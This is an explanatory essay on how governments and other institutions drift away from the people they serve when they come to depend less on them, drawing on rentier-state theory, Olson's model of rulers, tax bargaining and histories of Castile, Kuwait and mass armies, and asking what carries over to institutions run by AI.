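# How institutions have drifted away from the people they serve, and what carries over to institutions run by AI

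## What it means for an institution to drift from the people it serves

Governments, companies and associations exist to serve particular people, but sometimes they stop answering to those people without anyone planning it. In a hypothetical town of 4,000, residents fund the council through a property tax, and the clerk spends weeks every spring chasing late payers, who complain that the council hasn't earned the money. Then a mine opens and pays the council a royalty on every tonne of ore. Within five years the royalty covers nine-tenths of the budget. The council cuts the property tax to almost nothing, attendance at the annual budget meeting falls from eighty people to six, and the clerk now spends the spring on the mine's paperwork. When the bridge on the north road fails, the repair takes two years. When the council relied on the property tax, the farmers beyond the bridge would have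 refused to pay their tax bills, and the repair would have taken a season. The council has become less responsive to residents even though they still elect it every four years under the same rules and nobody has stolen any money.

Drift is a lasting loss of an institution's responsiveness to the people it exists to serve, whether or not anyone intended it. Those people are its constituents, such as a state's citizens, a union's members, a benefits office's claimants, or a company's shareholders or customers, depending on whom one thinks the company is for. Responsiveness is how much the institution's conduct changes when its constituents' needs or demands change.

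In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess measured responsiveness in this sense for India's sixteen major states between 1958 and 1992. They looked at how much public food distribution and disaster relief rose in response to falling food production and flood damage to crops. State governments responded more where newspaper circulation was higher and electoral accountability greater. The measure tracks how aid changes with need, not how much aid a government gives. Food distribution per head was about seven times higher in Kerala than in Madhya Pradesh, but a government could distribute a lot of food every year, whatever the harvest, without being responsive at all.

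Nor is responsiveness always a virtue. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, point out that people often call other citizens' demands "special interests" and praise officials for ignoring them. A claim of drift therefore has to say who the constituents are, and what they needed, before it says that the institution failed them. (Political scientists also speak of "policy drift" when rules stay unchanged while circumstances move, as when inflation eats away a minimum wage that has no link to prices.)

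### Drift without a villain

An institution's failure to serve people counts as drift only if it can be explained without supposing that anyone aimed at it. Individuals may still behave badly along the way. A councillor in the mining town might take a bribe over a paving contract, which would be a crime, but the empty budget meeting and the slow bridge can be explained without one. A coup or a theft from the treasury is not drift, because somebody sets out to take the power or the money.

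Lobbying that captures a regulator is hard to tell apart from drift. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say that proving capture requires a statement of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest, and signs that the industry worked for the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's profit from a rule proves little, since bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistakes can produce the same profit. A claim of drift also has to identify an interest and show a shift away from it, but instead of showing intent, it has to explain how people doing their ordinary jobs produced the result.

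Drift can be hard to tell from capture, as a letter of 1892 shows. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things", and that the wise course was to make use of it. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter. The letter also predicts both drift, in which the commission would come to share the railroads' outlook simply by aging, and capture, in which the railroads would set about using it.

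One weakness of the test is that people seldom write down their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, and those cases can easily be mistaken for drift.

### Explicit control and dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that can keep an institution serving its constituents. Explicit control is the formal means of steering it, such as votes, courts, contracts and complaints. Dependence is the institution's need for something its constituents can withhold, such as taxes, work, military service or purchases. In the mining town, residents had explicit control through elections, and the town depended on them for property tax. The town dropped the tax once it had money from the mine, but it still held elections.

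Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating governments' dependence on their people as a key reason states became more inclusive. A government needs people to staff its offices, pay its taxes and fight its wars. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever its rulers think of equality. Dictators face some of the same pressure, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security police. Those people, like other officials, have discretion, meaning they can judge a case, bend a rule or refuse an order.

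Dependence is easy to overlook. Elections have dates and published results, but there is no comparable record of how much a government needs its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues say that the significance of this dependence is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". That slightly overstates the point, since they cite oil states as places where the dependence is weak.

Clark and colleagues offer a further reason, from game theory. In their model, a government can take a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. Her continued loyalty, such as her investment or political support, is worth *L* to the government. If she withdraws it, for example by emigrating or moving her money, she gets *E*; if she puts up with the loss, she gets 0. Provided that *E* is below 1 (otherwise she would have no reason to be there), the government leaves her alone only when *L* is greater than 1 and *E*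 is greater than 0, meaning that it values her loyalty more than what it could take and she has a better option than submitting. A government that understands this never provokes her, so she never has to protest. An observer sees a quiet citizen and a well-behaved government, but no link between them.

People can also be quiet because they are in a weak position. East Germans had mostly kept silent since the Berlin Wall stopped them from leaving in 1961, and most observers thought the regime was stable and fairly independent of its people. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to leave. Protesters filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the party eventually gave way and opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the regime had depended on its citizens all along, but hadn't needed to listen to them because they had no credible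 way to leave.

Their model treats voting against the incumbent as a form of exit, so a politician who needs votes counts as dependent. To study what happens to an institution that still holds elections but no longer needs its voters for anything else, it is more useful to count votes as explicit control rather than dependence.

### Rents, windfalls and AI-run institutions

In economics, rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to bring that thing into use. If ore sells for 100 a tonne and mining it costs 60, including a normal return to the company, the remaining 40 is rent, and the royalty is the council's share of it. A rentier state lives largely on rents, in the classic case from foreign buyers, rather than on taxing its own population. Windfall is a wider term for public revenue from any source other than taxes on the people who benefit from the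 spending. Oil royalties, foreign aid and central government grants to a town are all windfalls.

An AI-run institution is one in which AI systems do most of the work, make most of the routine decisions or earn most of the revenue. An institution can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A tax office whose software settles nearly every case still collects its money from citizens, but few of its officials have any discretion left. A government funded by levies on AI companies might keep every human clerk and still have little need for its citizens' taxes.

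Kulveit and colleagues hypothesise that if institutions have stayed responsive largely because they depend on people, replacing people with AI could remove that dependence while every vote and every court remained. Democratic processes, they write, might "persist formally but become less meaningful". Neither people nor AI systems would have to plot this, because companies, governments and individuals would each have their own reasons for handing more tasks to AI, and each AI system could follow its instructions correctly throughout. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large-scale problems, in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Two months later, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that labour gives ordinary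 people leverage because no one can seize it from them, even by locking them up.

The hypothesis is disputed. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview of the problem by 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about how likely such scenarios are and lists the objection that advanced AI would itself help people avoid them. Duvenaud calls such help the biggest reason for hope but doubts that good advice is enough, because companies grow more bureaucratic with age even though everyone inside can see it happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence shrinks.

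Explicit control may also have mattered more than the hypothesis allows. Indian villagers in need of emergency food presumably had little revenue to withhold, yet state governments did more for them where newspapers and elections gave them influence over politicians. Vlandas argues in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* that in ageing democracies, the policies that win elections favour good pensions and low inflation. Most of the pensioners who benefit have stopped working, but they still vote. Neither case settles the matter, because both groups lived in states that still needed many other people, including the officials who moved the grain and the workers who paid for the pensions.

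To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where institutions came to depend less on the people they serve while the formal controls stayed the same. The closest historical cases are states and towns that came into money. No oil state was run by AI, so we can't simply use what happened in one to forecast what will happen in institutions that are. A causal mechanism might still carry over, and *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson 2024) likewise treats causal mechanisms as central to what holds across different places and times.

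### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are especially good at establishing the order of events. A historian of the mining town could learn from the council's minutes that the royalty came first, then the tax cut, then the empty meetings. But the historian probably picked the town because it had gone wrong. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions every time. Public inquiries have the same problem, since governments usually call them after a scandal. However, an inquiry may obtain documents and testimony that a historian would wait decades to see.

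Cross-country statistics include the countries where nothing went wrong, but they are vulnerable to confounding. Oil-rich countries also differ from others in region, history and neighbours, and any of these differences might explain how their governments behave. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, add a less obvious problem, which is that a data set of "all countries" contains only those that survived as countries. Suppose that oil helped some small monarchies stay independent while larger neighbours absorbed poorer ones. Oil and monarchy would then be correlated among today's states even if oil had never made any ruler less accountable.

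Natural experiments reduce confounding by comparing places where something close to luck decided which ones got the money, such as similar towns on either side of a line drawn by a royalty formula. Most of these places are small parts of larger states, where national courts, police and newspapers still operate, so they are poor guides to what happens when the national government itself gets the money.

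In a controlled experiment, researchers can randomly assign one group to pay a tax and another to receive a gift of the same size. If the groups then differ in how much they demand of an official, the likely cause is whether they paid the tax or received the gift. The experiment does not show whether those demands would reach a real official, or whether anything would change over twenty years. EGAP's guide for researchers, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, describes the classic worry that results from college students in a laboratory may not hold for the wider public. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) found that social scientists often invoke this kind of generality as an ideal but rarely make a rigorous case for it.

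Tests of AI agents isolate one step, usually a short task in a simulated office, but an institution's responsiveness depends on thousands of such tasks over many years. Forecasts about states funded by AI revenue directly address whether institutions would drift from the people they serve, but nobody can yet check them against a real case.

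## Theories of why rulers serve the people who fund them

Economists and political scientists have two main explanations of why a self-interested ruler would serve the people who fund him. In the first, he invests in them because safer, healthier and better-connected people produce more for him to tax. In the second, he gives them a say because they could otherwise withhold their money or take it elsewhere. In both, he governs well because he depends on their money, but the explanations differ on what happens when he gets money from another source.

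### Rulers who invest in what they tax

The economist Mancur Olson came to the first explanation while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily and pocketed much of the money, but he also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, so people have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A "stationary bandit", who holds one territory and keeps other thieves out, collects more over time by taking only part of each harvest, because his subjects then have a reason to plant. He also has a reason to pay for peace and anything else that makes the harvest bigger.

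How much a ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of national income. A ruler who collects a third of national income gets back a third of any increase in it, so he stops spending when another dollar would raise national income by less than three dollars. Further spending could still benefit the country, but he would get back less than he spent. The same arithmetic applies to whoever controls policy. A majority of voters earns wages and profits as well as collecting taxes, so it has a larger stake in national income than an autocrat does and prefers a lower tax rate. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income bears only 1% of what a subsidy costs the country, so it gains from pushing for the subsidy until that cost reaches a hundred times what the lobby receives.

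All of this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who is thinking only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and by repudiating his debts. Olson suggests that this gave subjects good reason to be sincere when they said "long live the king."

### A worked example

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire published a formal version of the argument in 1996, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate and extend. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Let *G* be what a ruler spends each year on public goods. Without taxes, his subjects would produce *Y*(*G*) = 80√*G*, so each extra unit of spending helps, but by less than the one before. A tax at rate *t* discourages work and cuts output to (1 − *t*)*Y*(*G*), of which the ruler collects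 the fraction *t*. He also receives a rent *R*, say from an oilfield. After paying for the public goods he keeps

*R* + *t*(1 − *t*)*Y*(*G*) − *G*.

The ruler's best tax rate is the one that maximizes *t*(1 − *t*). This product is zero at a rate of zero and at 100%, when nobody works, and it peaks at 0.25 when *t* = 0.5. At that rate, taxes bring in 0.25 × 80√*G*, or 20√*G*. One more unit of *G* brings in 10/√*G* in extra tax and costs 1, so the ruler stops spending when √*G* = 10, or *G* = 100. His subjects then produce 400. He takes 200 of it, spends 100 on public goods and keeps the other 100 plus the rent. The last unit of spending raises output by two, the reciprocal of his half share, as Olson's rule requires.

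The ruler's tax rate and spending do not depend on *R*. Whether the oilfield pays 0 or 10,000, he taxes at one half and spends 100, because each of those 100 units still brings back at least what it costs him. Extra income alone therefore does not reduce investment in people.

Now suppose that only a share *s* of output still depends on people. Automated mines produce the rest, and whatever the ruler takes from the mines counts towards *R*. Taxes on people now bring in 20*s*√*G*, and the best choice of *G* becomes 100*s*². When *s* is 0.5, spending on public goods falls from 100 to 25. When *s* is 0.1, it falls to 1. People's income after tax falls in the same proportion, from 200 to 50 and then to 2. The ruler bears them no more ill will than before and may be much richer, but improving their lives no longer pays. (AI could enter this calculation as a higher *R*, a lower *s* or both.)

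The second result depends on *G* being useful only to people. Automated mines also need ports and power lines, so the ruler would keep paying for those and cut spending on schools and clinics.

The first result depends on a ruler who always wants more money and runs no risk in getting it. A ruler with 10,000 from oil might not bother to run a tax office and a school system for another 100. He might also worry that educated subjects would throw him out, and the oil gives him more to lose. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, acknowledges that the king in this kind of model stays in power indefinitely without spending anything to do so, and faces no conflicts inside his government.

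With the same numbers, a government that served only its people, taking no rent and spending all its taxes on public goods, would tax at 25%, spend 225 and leave people with 675 after tax instead of 200. Azfar and McGuire report that the democratic tax rate is always lower than the autocrat's and that democratic spending on public goods is ordinarily higher. But in a later model where people choose how much to work, McGuire found that an autocrat might provide more public capital than a less grasping government, partly to make up for the damage done by the autocrat's taxes.

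Azfar and McGuire also show how an elected body can become useless under an autocrat without losing any of its powers. Suppose the ruler in the example lets his subjects elect a council that can add its own tax and spend the proceeds on more public goods. If the council adds one percentage point, it collects about 4. The public goods it buys raise people's after-tax income by about 4, but the tax costs them about 8. A council that cares only about its voters will therefore do nothing. Azfar and McGuire doubt that such a council would last, because a government that does nothing has no favours to hand out and would soon lose political support.

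Olson names the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire as rulers who took as much tax as they could. But Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, point to the Qing emperors of China, who collected relatively little tax even though they had more absolute power than Western European rulers and stronger rights over property and people. Evidently, a ruler can have the power to take money and still struggle to collect it, and the second explanation starts from that difficulty.

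### Taxpayers who can refuse or leave

A ruler may do better to bargain with taxpayers than to pursue every payment. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that governments in need of revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people they want to tax, so that those people pay more willingly. Taxpayers get a better deal the more mobile their assets are, so a merchant who can ship his silver to another port can bargain for more than a farmer whose wealth is in land. Bates and Lien present the model as an account of democracy's limits as well as its origins, since particular parts of the private sector can win control over policy while others do not.

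Mobility also avoids a problem Olson raises about popular resistance. In a country of a million people, each person would get about a millionth of the benefit of removing a tyrant but would bear all the risk and effort of her own part in it. Most people therefore stay at home, even when they would all gain from his removal. A tax strike has the same problem, but a merchant can move his silver without anyone else joining in.

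Margaret Levi, a political scientist, developed a broader version in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her theory, rulers try to maximise revenue, but their bargaining power and the costs of making and enforcing deals limit what they can get. Much of what they collect comes from "quasi-voluntary" compliance, in which people choose to pay but face punishment if they don't. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, applies the theory to a state where politicians had to satisfy a poor majority but the rich also had bargaining power. It concludes that the bargaining there still produced rule aimed at maximising revenue.

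Rent affects this kind of bargain in a way that it didn't affect investment. Suppose the ruler in the worked example needs a budget *B* of 150 a year to pay the soldiers and officials who keep him in power. With no rent, a complete tax strike leaves him with nothing, and he falls. With a rent *R* of 100, he is still 50 short. Once the rent reaches 150, he can survive the strike, although his tax rate and his spending on public goods haven't changed. Taxpayers might still get a lower rate out of him, because a strike would cost him the 100 he clears from taxation, but they won't get a parliament that could remove him. In this family of theories, a tax strike threatens the ruler only while *R* is below *B*, so a small increase in rent may matter a great deal if it brings *R* up to *B*, and little otherwise.

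The result holds only if taxpayers can carry out a strike. If the ruler can seize the money by force, or if the taxpayers can't coordinate and have nowhere to move their wealth, he doesn't need to bargain even when *R* is zero.

### England after 1688

The best-known case for tax bargaining is the English revolution of 1688–89, when Parliament's leaders replaced James II with William and Mary. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the settlement made the Crown's promises more credible. Earlier kings had promised to repay their loans and respect property, but nobody could make them keep their word. Once the Crown had accepted Parliament's control over taxation and the independence of the courts, lenders had better reason to trust it, and it could borrow far more.

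Olson explains the same settlement without a tax bargain. The civil wars of the seventeenth century had left no lasting winner. After the defeat of the Stuarts, no victorious group was strong enough to dominate the others, and none wanted the new monarchs to dominate them. The best each group could get was a Parliament that included all of them, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights as insurance. If he is right, the balance of force mattered more than the Crown's need for money.

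The main historical objection concerns medieval England. Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that the English crown was already unusually strong before Parliament took shape in the thirteenth century, largely because the king was the great nobles' landlord and could demand payments from them. This reverses the usual account, in which kings conceded a parliament to get money for war, and challenges Levi's view that England had stronger representation than France because its monarchs had less bargaining power. The king also ordered the nobles to attend Parliament and could punish those who stayed away. Towns and counties had to send representatives, pay their expenses, and give them full legal authority to bind the people at home to whatever the meeting decided. A knight's expenses could come to double the daily wage for military service.

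Boucoyannis says that powerful people had a reason to organise in Parliament because the king could already tax them. In much of continental Europe, where rulers could not compel the nobility and had to bargain with towns and localities, representative bodies stayed weak, and rulers eventually suppressed them. States with effective parliaments collected more tax per person than states without them, which supports her account and is hard to reconcile with the idea that parliaments arose to limit a needy king's demands. The American slogan about taxation and representation is also a poor example of a bargain, because Britain's demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation led to war.

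Her objection is strongest against the claim that parliaments begin through tax bargaining. She allows that bargaining may be key later, once an institution works and people are arguing over who belongs in it and what rights they have. The settlement of 1689 came at that later stage, so North and Weingast could be right about it even if the usual account of medieval parliaments is wrong.

Dependence on taxes still matters in her account, but it works through the taxpayers. In the bargaining story, parliament weakens because a king with a silver mine no longer needs his nobles' money and stops making concessions to them. In her account, parliament weakens without the king refusing the nobles anything, because he stops taxing them and they no longer have a reason to attend.

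### States that live on rent

Rentier state theory extends the bargaining argument to states that don't need taxes and so don't need to bargain over them. Hossein Mahdavy, an economist writing about Iran in 1970, used the term "rentier state" for countries that regularly receive substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), which dealt mainly with the Arab oil exporters. Beblawi stressed that in such a country only a few people produce the rent, while most are involved in distributing or spending it, and that the government receives it first. Luciani contrasted states that live by allocating income from abroad with states that have to draw on production at home.

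The political scientist Mick Moore argued that a state earns its revenue to the extent that it has to work with citizens to get it, and collecting royalties takes very little such work.

Wiens's *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2013) reviews how later writers thought rents would free rulers from their citizens. The most direct way is through low taxes. A ruler who doesn't need people to comply with a tax has nothing to negotiate with them about, and people who pay little have less reason to demand an account of how he spends the money.

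Rulers can use patronage, handing out public jobs in return for support. In a model by Robinson, Torvik and Verdier that Wiens describes, resource booms lead rulers to hand out more of these jobs. The model assumes that people produce less in them than they would in private firms, so a boom can leave the country poorer where institutions permit patronage. Patronage makes drift easy to miss, because citizens may receive good salaries from a government that ignores their needs.

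The last channel is repression, which a ruler can finance with the same rent. In Leonard Wantchekon's model, also in Wiens's review, the ruler spends the rent on patronage when armed rebellion is unlikely and on repression when it is likely. Either way, the rent has to reach him directly and be his to spend as he likes. He also needs people to carry out the repression, and they may want something in return.

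### Constraints that came before the money

Wiens's model adapts the game by Clark and colleagues, which has a single citizen, by splitting the population into ordinary citizens and an elite, such as army officers. The ruler has a benefit worth 1, which he can keep, spend on public goods that serve citizens generally, or spend on private favours for the elite. He serves a group only if its loyalty is worth more than 1 to him and it has a credible way to withdraw that loyalty. If neither group meets both conditions, he keeps the benefit, and if both groups do, he serves the one whose loyalty is worth more.

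Suppose the citizens' loyalty is worth 3 to the ruler, the officers' loyalty is worth 2, and both groups have an alternative to supporting him. The ruler therefore serves the citizens by providing public goods. Then oil revenue starts to fund the budget, and the value of the citizens' loyalty falls to 1.5. The citizens still meet both conditions, so the ruler would still serve them in the simpler game, but here he favors the officers instead. If the officers had no alternative, he could take their loyalty for granted and would continue to serve the citizens.

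A supporter's leverage over a ruler depends as much on a credible threat to leave as on the value of the support. A general whose support is vital has no leverage if any successor would dismiss him. Mineral wealth can also weaken the threat to leave, because the owner of a copper mine can't move the mine abroad.

Wiens argues that a ruler without rent may provide public goods even when he answers only to a few powerful supporters, because he needs money to keep their support and raises it by growing the economy. This ruler wants money mainly to stay in power, so once oil revenue covers that, he can neglect growth. In the worked example, by contrast, rent made no difference to public goods because the ruler wanted as much money as he could get. Whether rent reduces investment in people therefore depends on whether a ruler still wants more money once he has enough to stay in power.

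The timing of the rent also matters. Wiens calls institutions "restrictive" if they let a broad coalition of citizens check what the ruler does. A ruler who needs taxes may accept such institutions because people won't trust his promises without them. If the rent arrives before these institutions exist, he has no reason to accept them, and because he is unconstrained, he can both misuse the money and refuse reform. Wiens calls this a trap, and he expects little to come from advising such governments to publish their accounts and submit to oversight. He suggests looking for ways to make rulers rely more on taxing their citizens.

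Wiens expects the institutions to last if they were in place before the ruler stopped depending on citizens for revenue. Elections keep citizens' support valuable to the ruler, and a credible challenger lets citizens withdraw it. Wiens counts votes as a kind of support. If we count them as explicit control instead, he is claiming that explicit control can replace fiscal dependence, provided that it is firmly in place before that dependence ends.

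This half of the theory is weaker than the half about the trap. It holds only if rulers obey the existing rules while they bargain over the next ones, and a ruler with a large private income could spend it on judges or broadcasters. It also needs a measure of how restrictive institutions are that doesn't depend on how things turned out. Venezuela held elections throughout 1958–1999, while it was living on oil, and later slid into a debt crisis and the rule of Hugo Chávez. Wiens argues that this doesn't count against the theory, because presidents had wide discretion over oil money and Congress didn't oversee the budgets of the state agencies that did most of the spending. He may well be right, but if we can decide after a democracy fails that its institutions weren't restrictive enough, no case could refute the theory.

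### Observations that would separate the theories

A ruler who builds schools and consults his taxpayers fits both families of theories, so we can learn little about which is right from good conduct in ordinary times. We could learn more from a case where only one of the things the theories depend on changes.

One such change is a new rent that leaves people's work as productive as before. If the investment theory is right and rulers always want more money, spending on schools and roads should hold steady. If the bargaining theory is right, assemblies and rights should weaken, mostly around the point where the rent would cover the ruler's essential costs. If spending fell and assemblies and rights weakened too, that would suggest a ruler who has stopped caring about growth, like the one Wiens describes.

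A sharper test would be a blight that permanently halves what farms can produce, with no new income to replace the lost taxes. The investment theory implies that the ruler would spend less on farmers, because each road would bring in less revenue. The bargaining theory implies more deference to farmers, because the ruler is short of money and needs their cooperation more. The theories also differ over who benefits. The investment theory implies that two groups that respond equally well to public spending should receive similar investment. The bargaining theory implies that if one of them can move its wealth abroad, it should get more of a say.

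Testing Boucoyannis's account requires closer attention to the order of events. If taxpayers lose interest first, attendance and petitions should fall before the ruler withdraws any rights. Experiments on whether taxed people demand more of officials are relevant to that initial loss of interest. Simply comparing countries with and without oil is not a reliable test of Wiens's theory. He expects rents to preserve existing institutions, so their average effect on democracy could be close to zero even if he is right. Researchers have to sort countries by how constrained their rulers were before the oil money came, which not all statistical studies of oil states have done.

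Oil tends to raise the ruler's rent, and at the same time it can draw people away from productive work into competing for a share of the money, which makes each person worth less to him as a taxpayer. If he then spends less on schools, either family of theories can explain it.

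## Histories of states that needed their citizens less

Sixteenth-century Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, comes close to the case the theories describe, in which a state comes to need its citizens less. Its kings had to ask an assembly for new taxes, but then silver arriving by sea gave them another source of revenue. Oil did the same for Kuwait's rulers. The great powers came to need millions of soldiers, and later needed far fewer.

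### Castile's silver

In the late Middle Ages, the crown of Castile got most of its income from taxes that needed the approval of the Cortes, the kingdom's assembly. By the sixteenth century only the eighteen principal cities had full votes in the Cortes, so it mainly represented merchants and other wealthy townspeople. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, argue that Castile could have developed as England did, with the cities granting more tax in return for tighter limits on the crown. Castile's kings fought the kind of expensive wars that might have forced such a bargain.

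In 1519–20, Charles V showed how a king might avoid relying on his subjects' taxes. He wanted to sail north to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire, and the Cortes voted to authorise the voyage. The cities accused him of buying votes, disowned their representatives and revolted, which stopped him from collecting the levy. He sailed anyway, paying for the fleet with gold looted from the Aztecs, and the revolt failed.

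Large shipments of silver followed in the late 1540s, when the mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and Zacatecas in Mexico started producing. Private operators ran the mines and paid the crown a fifth of their output. Colonial revenue, almost all of it from silver, supplied about 15% of the crown's income in the third quarter of the century and 29% at its peak in 1587–89. Silver weakened the Cortes because the king could borrow against it, even though he still needed other revenue for about 70% of his budget and so had reason to fear a tax strike.

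Genoese bankers made Philip II of Spain short-term loans, which he repaid with silver when the fleets arrived. As security he gave them perpetual bonds that paid interest out of existing taxes. The bankers could sell these bonds to Castilian investors. None of this required the consent of the Cortes. By 1598 the outstanding bonds were worth seven years of crown revenue, whereas Henry VIII of England had owed about two years' worth.

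In 1575 Philip II's debts outran his income, so he suspended payments and asked the Cortes to triple the yield of the main sales tax. If it refused, he would collect the tax himself at the full legal rate of 10%, instead of the 2–3% the cities were paying. The cities knew he didn't have the officials to do it, and they held out. Meanwhile his soldiers in Flanders, unpaid for over a year, sacked the loyal city of Antwerp, and the Dutch revolt against him spread. The Cortes then agreed to double the tax and added a temporary levy. It got few concessions in return and no say over spending. According to Drelichman and Voth, many holders of the defaulted bonds were prominent townspeople, who probably preferred a tax rise to a longer default. The Cortes still had its veto, but the king had already spent the money, and refusing him now could mean losing a war.

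Drelichman and Voth don't think he could have done the same without silver by borrowing against taxes the Cortes hadn't yet granted. Bankers lent kings who offered no security at most about two years' revenue, and in their view the Genoese would not have gambled on the Cortes agreeing to pay. Their inference is reasonable, but Drelichman and Voth concede that what would have happened without Potosí "defies analysis".

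The cities did better after 1588, when the defeat of the Armada cost Philip a full year's revenue. They granted him new excises, the *millones*, for a few years at a time. The grants came with conditions, and a commission dominated by the cities was supposed to check that he met them. The crown diverted the money anyway. From the 1620s the king packed the commission with his own men, and in 1647 his finance council absorbed it. After 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

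The dates fit poorly with a simple story about silver. Silver's share of revenue peaked just before the Cortes won the conditions on the *millones*, and the assembly faded away while silver income was falling. If dependence were all that mattered, a king running short of silver should have had to concede more. The historian Charles Jago, whose research Drelichman and Voth use, took the revival of the Cortes under the *millones* seriously. They reply that it happened "mainly on paper", and that arrangements made during the silver boom outlasted it. The crown had also gained much of its power before the silver came. Ferdinand and Isabella had brought judges, nobles and bishops under royal control, and the cities had lost their revolt more than twenty years before silver was discovered at Potosí.

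Historians also disagree about when Castile's economy began to decline, some saying the late sixteenth century and others several decades later. Charotti compares Spain with a statistical model of Spain without the treasure, and estimates that the treasure made income per head close to 40% higher by 1600 but 40% lower by 1750. Those figures measure prosperity, though, and a country can grow poorer without its government becoming less responsive.

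### Kuwait's merchants and the ruling family

Before oil, Kuwait depended on pearls and trade, and its ruler depended on the merchants who controlled both. As Crystal (1990) describes in *Kuwait on the eve of oil*, the merchants had access to the palace through marriage and through the *majlis*, the customary gathering where men brought their business to the ruler. In the 1930s the pearl industry was failing, the Depression had hurt trade, and Saudi Arabia had imposed an embargo. Kuwait had also just signed an oil concession, and according to Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States*, the leading merchants wanted to stop the ruling Al-Sabah family from keeping the expected income to itself.

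In 1938 Kuwait's merchants won an elected Legislative Council. The minutes of its closed meetings, which Alebrahim (2021) examines in *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement*, show that it made decisions independently of the ruling sheikh. It lasted only months, and the authorities forcibly shut down its successor in 1939. Oil exports began in 1946. Crystal's *State formation and oil* (1990) describes what followed as an unspoken bargain, "a trade of wealth for formal power". The merchants withdrew from formal politics, and their children and grandchildren had privileged access to the oil money.

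The ruler defeated the councils seven years before the first oil exports, so oil revenue can't explain that defeat, though it may explain why the merchants didn't resume the fight. The ruler needed their money in 1938, but by the 1950s he had money of his own to hand out.

Whether this was drift depends on who counts as a constituent. Alebrahim objects that Crystal and others reduce the events of 1938 to a contest between sheikhs and merchants, leaving out the pearl divers, labourers, Bedouin, villagers and Shia who made up most of the population. The council had no Shia members, Shia residents demonstrated, and people from several villages sided with the ruler. Most Kuwaitis had never had the political influence that the merchants lost. Oil revenue also paid for a new welfare system, so the government may have done more for divers' families even as it became less responsive to merchants.

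The political scientist Michael Herb explained the survival of the Gulf monarchies differently in *All in the Family* (1999). In his account, the Al-Sabah responded to the crisis of 1938 by replacing merchants in the administration with relatives, and the other Gulf families later did the same. Relatives of the ruler typically run the interior, defence and foreign ministries, and a prince who is passed over for the throne gets an office as consolation. The family therefore has less reason to split and more capacity to put down a threat. Herb points out that the monarchies of Iraq, Libya and Iran fell in 1958, 1969 and 1979 despite their oil, while those of Jordan and Morocco survived with little or none.

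Herb's evidence is strong against the claim that oil keeps kings in power, but weaker against the claim that it makes them less responsive, because a shah who stops listening to his subjects may be more likely to fall. Herb explains why the ruling family kept power, and Crystal explains why the merchants stopped asking for a share of it, so both could be right. Their accounts also partly fit together, since a ruler who no longer needs merchants still needs people to run the ministries and the police, and in Kuwait he came to rely on his relatives.

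Kuwait's later history fits poorly with the simplest version of rentier state theory. Abdullah al-Salim, who had chaired the 1938 council, was the ruler when Kuwait became independent in 1961. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* describes him and other veterans of the council as pivotal in shaping the 1962 constitution. Kuwaitis elected their first National Assembly in January 1963, when the state was living on oil revenue. The assembly quarrelled with cabinets for decades, and rulers closed it more than once. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil money did not prevent an elected assembly from forming, but the assembly never gained enough power to stop a ruler from dissolving it.

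### Armies that needed everyone

States have needed their people as soldiers as well as taxpayers. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) presents a theory of voting rights in which a mass army is effective only if conscripts are willing to make an effort, so a ruler facing a dangerous enemy may gain by giving them a stake in the country. Britain introduced conscription in 1916. In 1918 it abolished the property requirement for male voters and gave the vote to women over thirty who met a property test. David Lloyd George, prime minister at the time, later said that conscription had shown the country how unjust it was to make millions of men risk their lives for policies they had no part in shaping.

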